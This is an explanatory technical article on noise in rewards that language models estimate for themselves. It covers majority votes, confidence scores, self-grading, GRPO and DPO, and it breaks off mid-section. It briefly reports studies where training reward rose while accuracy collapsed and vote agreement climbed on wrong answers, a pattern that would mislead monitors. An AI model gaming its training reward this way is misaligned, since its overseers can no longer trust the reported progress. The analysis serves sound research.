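# Noise and uncertainty in the rewards that language models estimate for themselves

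## What is a self-estimated reward?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and writes by drawing one piece at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then improve its ability to follow instructions or solve problems in a later stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an update makes responses with high rewards more likely. A self-estimated reward is computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without an answer key, a human rating or a separate checker.

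A self-estimated reward can be wrong, and the model then trains on the error. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *Genius*, a paper on training with questions that come without answers, that the unsupervised setting "inevitably induces the intrinsic noise and uncertainty". How much harm the errors do depends on how the reward is constructed and on the rule that turns it into an update, so both need to be defined exactly.

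### Policy, rollout and reward

In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a small model generated its own practice questions, including 563 + 247 − 189, whose correct answer is 621. A language model given this problem as its prompt assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the product of the token probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy. One rollout may add 563 and 247 to get 810, subtract 189 and end in 621, while another may contain a borrowing error and end in 631.

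The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number assigned to the rollout. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues treat question answering as a one-step problem, in which the whole response is a single action with a single reward. As a result, in the rollout that ends in 631, the correct addition gets the same reward as the incorrect subtraction that follows it.

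Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $r(x,y)$ over prompts and over rollouts from the current policy. Policy-gradient methods do so by means of the identity

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make rollout $y$ more probable. The reward weights that direction. The trainer samples some rollouts, averages the weighted directions into an estimate $\hat g$, and takes the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \hat g$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. With rewards of 1 and 0, rollouts ending in 621 move the parameters in the directions that make those rollouts more probable. Rollouts ending in 631 have zero weight, and tend to lose probability only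 because the total must stay at one.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states this identity on the condition that the reward does not depend explicitly on $\theta$. An answer key meets this condition, but strictly speaking, a score computed from the model's own probabilities does not. Practitioners usually compute the scores first and then treat them as fixed numbers while taking the step.

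### Where a reward can come from

For arithmetic, the obvious source of the reward is an answer key. A short program extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with the correct answer, 621. For programming tasks, a program runs the submitted code against tests. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Where no such check exists, developers have mostly relied on people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The comparisons for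 InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, covered about 33,000 prompts (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The remaining source is the model under training, and the reason for using it is partly cost. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that answer keys in mathematics need experts to write the solutions, and that code needs thorough test suites and somewhere to run them. Many questions also have no agreed answer to put in a key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) opens with the longer-term argument that reliable labels become harder to obtain at any price as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields. This is arguably also a reason for caution, because experts who cannot check an answer cannot easily check the model's estimate of it either.

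### Four families of estimate

He et al. divide the rewards a model can supply for itself into those based on agreement and those based on certainty. They exclude self-grading from their analysis, treating it as a separate, general-purpose line of work. Adding self-grading and the step values used in Genius makes four families of self-estimated reward.

One kind of self-estimated reward is agreement among rollouts. The trainer samples several solutions to one problem and rewards those with the most common final answer, on the assumption that answers which recur tend to be correct. This requires answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits arithmetic but not essays. Chen and colleagues use it for arithmetic because checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it. For programming, they have the model write five unit tests with each problem and reward a solution by the share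 of tests it passes. That reward is only partly self-estimated, since the model writes the tests but a computer runs them.

A confidence score can be computed from a single rollout. It is higher when the model's probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens as it wrote, and lower when they were spread widely. Zhao and colleagues use such a score as the only reward in their method, Intuitor, citing evidence that models are less confident on problems they find difficult. The score works for any text because it doesn't require extracting an answer, but a rollout that reaches 631 with concentrated probabilities throughout also scores high.

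A model can also grade its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompt the model to judge each of its responses and award up to five points, one for each of five criteria that run from basic relevance to expert quality. Because the grades vary between samples, they take three and average them. In the running example, a correct grade for the solution ending in 631 depends on the model detecting the mistake it made when it wrote the solution.

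The fourth family scores a single reasoning step instead of a whole response. Suppose a partial solution has reached 810. The next step might subtract 189 column by column, or subtract 200 and add back 11. In Genius, the model writes a continuation from each candidate step. The step's value is the continuation's mean log-probability, which Xu and colleagues call the foresight score.

### The majority-vote reward, worked through

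Let $a_1, \dots, a_G$ be the final answers of $G$ rollouts to one prompt. The reward for rollout $i$ is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the rollouts that gave answer $a$, and $\arg\max$ picks the answer with the highest count. That answer, $\hat a$, is the pseudo-label, which the training procedure treats as correct because the model gave it most often. Despite the name, the winner needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this reward with 64 rollouts for the vote and kept 32 of them for the update. *SpeCal* (2026) still gives it as the representative approach.

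Suppose eight rollouts for 563 + 247 − 189 end in 621, 621, 631, 621, 721, 621, 631 and 621. The pseudo-label is 621, with five votes. Those five rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, the same rewards an answer key would give. Now suppose that four had ended in 631, three in 621 and one in 721. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the four rollouts that ended in 631 would get 1 even though they are wrong, and the three correct ones would get 0.

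### From rewards to updates: GRPO

Raw rewards make for erratic updates, since a handful of samples can come out high or low by chance. The common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy earns on average for that prompt, which steadies the gradient without changing its expected value. What remains is the advantage: how much better a rollout did than the model's usual performance. Older algorithms train an additional network, often about as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the average reward of the group instead:

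$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The numerator compares rollout $i$ with the others for the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards puts easy and hard prompts on one scale. Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage. With five rewards of 1 and three of 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives the advantages below.

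| Votes among eight rollouts | Final answer | Reward by vote | Advantage by vote | Advantage by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 621 leads | 621 (five rollouts) | 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| 621 leads | 631 (two rollouts) | 0 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 621 leads | 721 (one rollout) | 0 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 631 leads | 631 (four rollouts) | 1 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 631 leads | 621 (three rollouts) | 0 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
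| 631 leads | 721 (one rollout) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

A negative advantage lowers a rollout's probability, so when 631 leads, the update makes the model less likely to produce the correct solutions.

The full GRPO objective, which training maximises, adds two restraints. In the form that Lambert gives for whole responses, it is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

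The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and taking the minimum removes the incentive to move a rollout's probability beyond that range in the desired direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. *DeepSeekMath* applies the same expression token by token.

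Dividing by the standard deviation matters a good deal when the rewards come from a vote. If all eight rollouts agree, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If seven agree and one differs, the seven get +0.38 each and the other gets −2.65. Lambert notes that this scaling favours prompts on which nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong, and that some researchers drop the division for that reason. When the rewards come from a vote rather than an answer key, the one rollout that gets the large penalty may be the only correct one.

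### From preferences to updates: DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced for human ratings, learns from preference pairs instead of numerical rewards. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, $y_w$ marked as better and $y_l$ as worse. The derivation starts from the usual RLHF goal of maximising reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy that does this best is known in closed form:

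$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ then yields a loss that training can minimise directly, with no reward model:

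$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, u(y_w) - \beta\, u(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad u(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $u(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the response more probable than under the reference model. Let $y_w$ be a solution ending in 621 and $y_l$ one ending in 631. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of $y_w$ by 2 and lowers that of $y_l$ by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference between the implicit rewards is 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47.

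Rafailov and colleagues also show that the update weights each pair by $\sigma$ of the implicit reward of $y_l$ minus that of $y_w$, so pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to their label get the most weight. In the example, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38, but it would now be 0.62 if the labels had been the wrong way round. This weighting is sensible when careful raters supplied the labels, but less so when the model did.

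### From STaR to label-free training

The idea of training a model on its own reasoning is older than the idea of letting it estimate the reward. In the 2022 paper *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on many problems, kept the solutions whose final answer matched the answer key, trained on those and repeated the cycle. They describe this filter as an approximate policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0, so the reward came from the answer key and not from the model's own estimate. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, the model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on examples without reasoning.

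Also in 2022, Wang and colleagues showed that sampling several solutions and returning the most frequent answer, a technique they called self-consistency, works better than a single attempt. At first this was only a way to answer questions. Huang and colleagues then used the majority vote to select training data, fine-tuning a model on the solutions that agreed with its own majority answer.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* also used the model itself as the grader, but still relied on some human data. Yuan and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading built from human rankings. The model then graded its own responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a DPO pair. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% in the first version to 20.4% in the third. Some areas,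 including mathematics and logical reasoning, did not improve.

The methods of 2025 used no labels for the training questions. Genius combined simulated step values with a modified DPO loss, while TTRL and Intuitor used GRPO but replaced the answer key, TTRL with the majority vote and Intuitor with the confidence score. Zuo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, without giving it the answers. Its accuracy on those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure slightly lowered accuracy, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zhao and colleagues compared rewards more directly by training one small model on the same mathematics problems with different rewards. Its accuracy on a separate test set started at 54.4% and reached 63.6% with an answer key, 63.6% with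 the vote and 61.2% with confidence alone.

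## Why does removing outside labels make the reward noisy?

An answer key gives the true answer, which the rollouts do not. The majority vote is the simplest case to analyse because it is only a count. It can fail because the policy's most frequent answer is wrong, or because a small sample happens to favour another answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call the first problem population-majority bias and the second finite-rollout variation, and derive how the two combine.

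### Splitting the error of a vote

Suppose that a problem has only two possible answers, say 621 and 631, and let $\rho$ be the probability that one rollout from the current policy ends in the correct one. The trainer samples $m$ independent rollouts, with $m$ odd so that there are no ties. Three quantities describe what can go wrong:

- $B$ is 1 if the policy's more probable answer is wrong, which with two answers means $\rho < 1/2$, and 0 if it is right.
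- $V$ is the probability that the winner of the vote differs from the policy's more probable answer.
- $U$ is the probability that the winner of the vote is wrong.

If the policy leans towards the correct answer, the vote is wrong exactly when the sample misses that lean, so $U = V$. If the policy leans towards the wrong answer, the vote is wrong unless the sample misses the lean, so $U = 1 - V$. One formula covers both cases:

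$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V) = B + (1-2B)\,V.$$

Take five rollouts and $\rho = 0.6$. The vote is wrong if at most two rollouts are correct, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317.$$

A policy that is right 60% of the time still produces a wrong pseudo-label on 31.7% of attempts. With $\rho = 0.4$, the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and the same sum gives the chance that the wrong answer loses the vote. $V$ is again 0.317, but $B = 1$, so the vote is wrong 68.3% of the time. More rollouts lower the first error rate and raise the second.

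| Rollouts $m$ | Vote wrong if $\rho = 0.6$ | Vote wrong if $\rho = 0.4$ | Upper bound on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.7% | 68.3% | 90.5% |
| 25 | 15.4% | 84.6% | 60.7% |
| 65 | 5.1% | 94.9% | 27.3% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 97.9% | 13.3% |

When the policy favors a wrong answer to a prompt, the label can be correct only if the sampled answers are unrepresentative of the policy, and a larger sample makes that less likely.

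The last column comes from a concentration bound, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Score each rollout 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, so that the expected average is $\rho$. For the vote to miss the policy's lean, the observed average has to land on the other side of 1/2, a distance of at least $|\rho - 1/2|$ from where it should be. Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of such a deviation:

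$$V \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

The bound is loose for small samples, as the table shows, but it correctly shows that the error falls exponentially in the number of rollouts, at a rate set by the square of the distance from an even split. The error therefore falls slowly near an even split. Bringing $V$ below 5% takes 67 rollouts at $\rho = 0.6$ and about 6,800 at $\rho = 0.51$. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives the same dependence for problems with many answers, where the number of rollouts a vote needs grows as $1/\Delta^2$ and $\Delta$ is the gap in probability between the two most likely answers.

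How much a policy's sampled answers agree varies widely from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts for each of 83 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all the rollouts agreed on some problems, while on others the answers were highly fragmented. When they trained the same model with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per problem, the larger counts made the pseudo-labels and accuracy steadier, as a smaller $V$ should.

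### What more data does not fix

Wrong labels would matter less if a large enough training set averaged them out. Wang and colleagues examine this for a version of DPO in which the current policy generates the preference pairs, each with one rollout that agrees with the vote as the winner and one that disagrees as the loser. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss that a trained model $f$ would have if every pair carried its true label. Let $\tilde R(f;S)$ be its average loss on the $N$ pseudo-labelled pairs $S$ that it trained on, which is the only loss anyone can observe. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

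$$R(f) \le \tilde R(f;S) + \mathbb{E}_x[U] + G_N(f,\delta;S).$$

The last term, $G_N$, is the usual error from learning on a finite sample, and it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The middle term is the vote's error rate averaged over prompts, or one minus the label accuracy. Wang and colleagues assume that the model's scores are bounded and rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. Reversing the label on one pair can then change its loss by at most 1, so the average loss on the pseudo-labels differs from the average loss on the true labels by at most the share of reversed pairs.

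If every prompt has a $\rho$ at least $\gamma$ away from 1/2, the decomposition splits that middle term in two:

$$R(f) \le \tilde R(f;S) + \alpha + e^{-2m\gamma^2} + G_N(f,\delta;S),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of prompts on which the policy's more probable answer is wrong. Adding prompts shrinks $G_N$. Adding rollouts shrinks the exponential term. Neither touches $\alpha$. Suppose, for instance, that $\rho$ is 0.6 on 70% of the prompts and 0.4 on the other 30%. With five rollouts the vote is wrong 42.7% of the time, with 101 rollouts 30.8%, and no number of rollouts takes it below 30%.

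However, this is an upper bound, so a large $\alpha$ makes failure possible but not certain. The derivation assumes that every wrong label does as much harm as it can. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the actual harm is often much smaller, because each update sums over many prompts and changes parameters that all of them share. Wrong labels then do lasting damage only to the extent that their errors push the parameters in a common direction. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on majority-vote rewards and, after 20 steps, compared the vote's update with the one an answer key would have produced from the same rollouts. The majority was correct on only 35% of prompts, yet the vote's update contained 98% of the answer key's update, plus a smaller component in another direction.

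This result is striking but fairly narrow. The comparison leaves out prompts on which an answer key would give every rollout the same reward, including those the model never solves, and the training runs lasted only 26 steps. Even in these short runs, training with the answer key improved accuracy more. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a 64-rollout vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps on vote rewards, and to 84.5% with the key. So the bound probably overstates the damage from any single update, but $\alpha$ still does some harm.

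### Why the samples do not show the bias

The trainer could drop the prompts that make up $\alpha$ if it could identify them, but it can't do so from the rollouts alone. Suppose the policy ends in 621 with probability 0.6 and in 631 with probability 0.4. Then $\rho = 0.6$ and $B = 0$ if the true answer is 621, while $\rho = 0.4$ and $B = 1$ if it is 631. Any particular set of rollouts is equally probable in both cases, because its probability depends on the policy and not on the true answer. The same holds for anything computed from the rollouts, such as the winner's share of the vote or the model's confidence in it. No test on those quantities can therefore separate the two cases, which makes $B$ what statisticians call unidentifiable.

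*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for groups of AI agents built on similar models. It assumes that the agents share one internal representation of the input, and that their outputs depend on the truth only through that representation. Unless the representation determines the truth, some error remains no matter how many agents vote, and no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Eight samples from a single policy are an extreme case, because the same parameters produce all of them.

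Wang and colleagues observed this in training when they adapted another 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 2025 AIME problems, which were far too hard for it. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed close to zero throughout, while the winning answer's average share of the vote rose towards 100%. Anyone monitoring only the agreement would have thought the run was a success. For this reason, Wang and colleagues designed their modified DPO loss to address finite-rollout variation and did not try to correct the bias.

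Agreement can still be evidence that an answer is correct. The assumption behind the vote may well hold across a collection of problems, but that depends on the model and the problems, and someone has to check it against true answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that on some sets of problems, agreement and the probability that the answer is wrong both approach 100%.

The same paper shows that a wrong answer can reach high agreement only if the model's errors are concentrated on it. If errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, neither can exceed half of the rollouts, so any answer with more than half must be correct. With three equally likely wrong answers, the threshold falls to a third. With only one wrong answer, no level of agreement guarantees a correct answer. In the cases where the leading answer was wrong, the effective number of competing wrong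 answers had a median between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the typical threshold at about 67% to 75% agreement. Estimating this number requires knowing which answers are wrong, so a trainer without labels cannot calculate the threshold for a given problem.

In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical benchmarks. Of those unanimous answers, 13.4% were wrong on one benchmark, 17.7% on another and 22.3% on the third. Variation in the written reasoning behind identical answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 consensus answers tested. Retrieved documents containing counter-evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The unidentifiability argument doesn't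 rule out this result, because the documents added information from outside the model.

### More answers, and rollouts that are not independent

The exact identity depends on having only two possible answers, but most mathematics problems have far more. With more answers, the correct one can win the vote with less than half of the rollouts. For example, a correct answer with probability 0.4 leads if three wrong answers have probability 0.2 each. When the policy's most probable answer is wrong and the sampled vote doesn't select it, the vote may select another wrong answer instead of the correct one, so $U$ can be larger than $1-V$. A wrong label also no longer reverses every reward, because rollouts with other wrong answers still correctly get 0.

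The main conclusion survives. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that with any finite number of answers the vote converges exponentially fast on the policy's most probable answer, right or wrong. If that answer is wrong and has probability $p_1$, and the correct one has probability $p_2$, the chance that $m$ rollouts return the correct answer is at most

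$$\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}\right)^2\right)^m.$$

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $p_1 = 0.5$ and the correct answer with probability $p_2 = 0.2$, a vote of 64 rollouts selects the correct answer at most 1.1% of the time, even though about 13 of the rollouts contain it.

Li and Long also counted how often a wrong answer wins the vote. With nine rollouts per problem on MATH-500, a widely used benchmark, this happened on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. For both models, the correct answer appeared among the nine but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems, and it never appeared on roughly another fifth. Nine rollouts are too few to tell bias from variation on any one problem, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution may have cut off some correct attempts. Still, with more than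 a quarter of the pseudo-labels wrong, a model would be training on a lot of error.

The independence assumption holds by construction if the trainer draws every rollout separately from an unchanged policy. It fails if the rollouts share a random factor, and extra rollouts then help less than the formula suggests. In the extreme case where all $m$ rollouts are copies of one another, the vote is no better than a single rollout, and at $\rho = 0.6$, $V$ stays at 0.4 for any $m$.

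Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, model such a common factor and argue that it makes the vote a biased estimate of the reward. Their theorem compares the average reward of the answer that wins the vote with that of a single rollout. These averages differ even when the rollouts are independent, so the theorem does not isolate the harm done by dependence. For example, at $\rho = 0.6$ and with many independent rollouts, the winning answer earns 1 and the average rollout earns 0.6. Their experiment is more suggestive. When they varied the sampling temperature and related settings, the accuracy of vote-based training fell sharply as the rollouts shared more of their tokens. But heavy overlap can also mean that the policy has concentrated on a few responses, which is a different problem from dependence between samples.

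### What the vote throws away

Du and colleagues also object to how the losing answers are rewarded. In their example, a wrong answer gets seven votes and the correct one gets four. The correct answer then gets the same reward as an answer that appeared once by accident, so the training signal loses the difference between four votes and one.

They state the loss in terms of mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let $Y$ be a random rollout, $R(Y)$ its true reward and $R_{\mathrm{MV}}(Y;P)$ the reward it gets from a vote over the set of rollouts $P$. Their theorem is

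$$I\big(R(Y);\, R_{\mathrm{MV}}(Y;P)\big) \le I\big(R(Y);\, Y\big).$$

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, by which nothing computed from $Y$ can carry more information about $R(Y)$ than $Y$ itself does. The inequality applies to the vote's reward because, once $Y$ is known, the other rollouts add no information about whether $Y$ is correct.

Majority voting loses information about the true reward when it gives the correct answer and a wrong answer the same reward. Suppose the policy ends in 631 with probability 0.5, in the correct answer 621 with probability 0.3 and in 721 with probability 0.2, and the trainer samples enough rollouts for 631 to win the vote. The true reward is 1 with probability 0.3, so its uncertainty is 0.88 bits. A rollout with a vote reward of 1 is certainly wrong, but one with a vote reward of 0 could have ended in either 621 or 721. On average, the vote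 reward removes 0.40 of the 0.88 bits. The rest remains because the vote doesn't distinguish between the two minority answers.

A settled vote loses information about the true rewards only if there are at least three possible answers and the majority is wrong. If 621 had been the most probable answer, the vote would have reproduced the true rewards exactly. With only two answers, a settled vote gives either the true rewards or their exact reverse, and a reversal loses no mutual information. Du and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that some information is lost whenever responses with different true rewards are possible.

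The theorem also has limited practical meaning, because its right-hand side is the information that an answer key would provide. Any reward estimated without labels satisfies the same inequality. Du and colleagues replace the vote with a reward based on how frequent and how confident each answer is, which keeps 621 ahead of 721 in this example. But frequency alone would still put 631 ahead of both, so preserving more of the answer distribution reduces the influence of a wrong majority without showing that it is wrong.

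### Labels that move with the policy

Everything so far holds the policy fixed, and Wang and colleagues apply their analysis to one update at a time. The update changes $\rho$, and with it $B$, $V$ and the label. This is the main difference between a vote and an answer key with mistakes in it. If 5% of the entries in a key are wrong, the same 5% stay wrong throughout training.

For the same number of wrong labels, a majority vote is also likely to mislead the policy more than an answer key with random errors. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that in this kind of training a wrong label has an effect only if the policy sometimes produces that answer. Suppose that a typing error in the key for the running example gives 6,210. No rollout ends in 6,210, so all of them get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from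 the prompt. Yang and colleagues call such a label inactive. If the key instead gives 631, which the policy does produce, those rollouts get a positive advantage and become more probable, and the label is active. A wrong majority label is always active because it is the most common answer among the rollouts.

Vote-based training usually recomputes the label at each step. For example, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) takes a new vote over 32 rollouts for every prompt in every batch. As the policy improves, it can correct its own earlier labels, which a fixed answer key does not allow, but it can also replace correct labels with wrong ones.

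Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual MATH-500 problems while a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on votes of 64 rollouts. They looked at the problems on which the model ended up worse than it began, or was wrong throughout. On these problems, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. Some decline was inevitable because Lin and colleagues selected problems with bad outcomes. But many of these labels were right at first, so a single measurement of label accuracy before training would have missed the decline. The decline was smaller in the stronger models they tested.

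The errors of a vote can also push a model consistently toward one answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tests whether these errors behave like independent noise or like a bias of the policy, by recording which answers a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave at each step. The answers converged on 1 whatever the question, whereas independent errors would have scattered over many values. The average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose true answer is 1.

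Freezing the labels before training would stop this drift, but the update would then contain less of the answer key's update. Wilson and colleagues relabelled the rollouts from step 20 of their run with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These older labels were correct on 33% of prompts, against 35% for the current policy's labels. Yet the resulting update contained only 63% of the answer key's update, compared with 98% for the current policy's labels.

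## What errors do confidence scores and self-grading introduce?

Confidence scores and grades, unlike votes, work on essays as well as arithmetic, but they depend on much more than the final answer, so a rollout's length or wording can change its reward even when the answer stays the same.

### Four measures of confidence

At each position $t$ in a rollout of $T$ tokens, the model assigns a probability $p_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary and samples one token, $y_t$. Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a score called self-certainty, which compares each $p_t$ with the uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, which uses entropy instead. The entropy $H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$ is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens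 are equally likely, so RENT uses the negative of its average as the reward. Two simpler scores use only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

| Score | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \Vert p_t)$ | Very low probabilities for most of the vocabulary |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Probability concentrated on few tokens |
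| Mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Drawing probable tokens |
| Whole-sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Drawing probable tokens, and few of them |

The foresight score in Genius is also a mean log-probability, computed on a simulated continuation.

Suppose the model writes the wrong answer 631 as three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole-sequence probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the mean log-probability is (−0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223)/3 = −0.34.

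The other two scores depend on the whole distribution at each position. The rows below show two possible distributions for the second digit, with the vocabulary simplified to 2, 3, 4 and 7. In the first row, the model splits its probability almost evenly between 2 and 3, and so between 621 and 631. In the second, it strongly favours 3.

| Probabilities of 2, 3, 4 and 7 | Entropy | Self-certainty |
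|---|---|---|
| 0.498, 0.5, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

The second distribution is more confident by entropy, as most people would expect, but the first is more confident by self-certainty. This is because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, and the first distribution makes 4 and 7 a tenth as likely as the second does. Since nearly all tokens in a real vocabulary are unlikely, self-certainty mostly measures how low a probability the model gives them.

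Entropy and mean log-probability are more closely related. Averaged over the tokens the model might draw, $\log p_t(y_t)$ equals $-H(p_t)$, and He and colleagues call the mean log-probability "trajectory-level entropy". But entropy depends on the distribution, not on which token is drawn, so a rollout that draws 2 and one that draws 3 get the same entropy score for that position. RENT's reward therefore doesn't favour the right answer over the wrong one at the step that decides between them.

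### Why confidence is not correctness

The true answer appears in none of these formulas, so the case for them rests on a correlation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show what the formulas do whether or not that correlation holds. They start from an approximation for how one update changes the policy's entropy:

$$H(\pi_{k+1}) - H(\pi_k) \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_k(y \mid x),\, A(x,y)\big).$$

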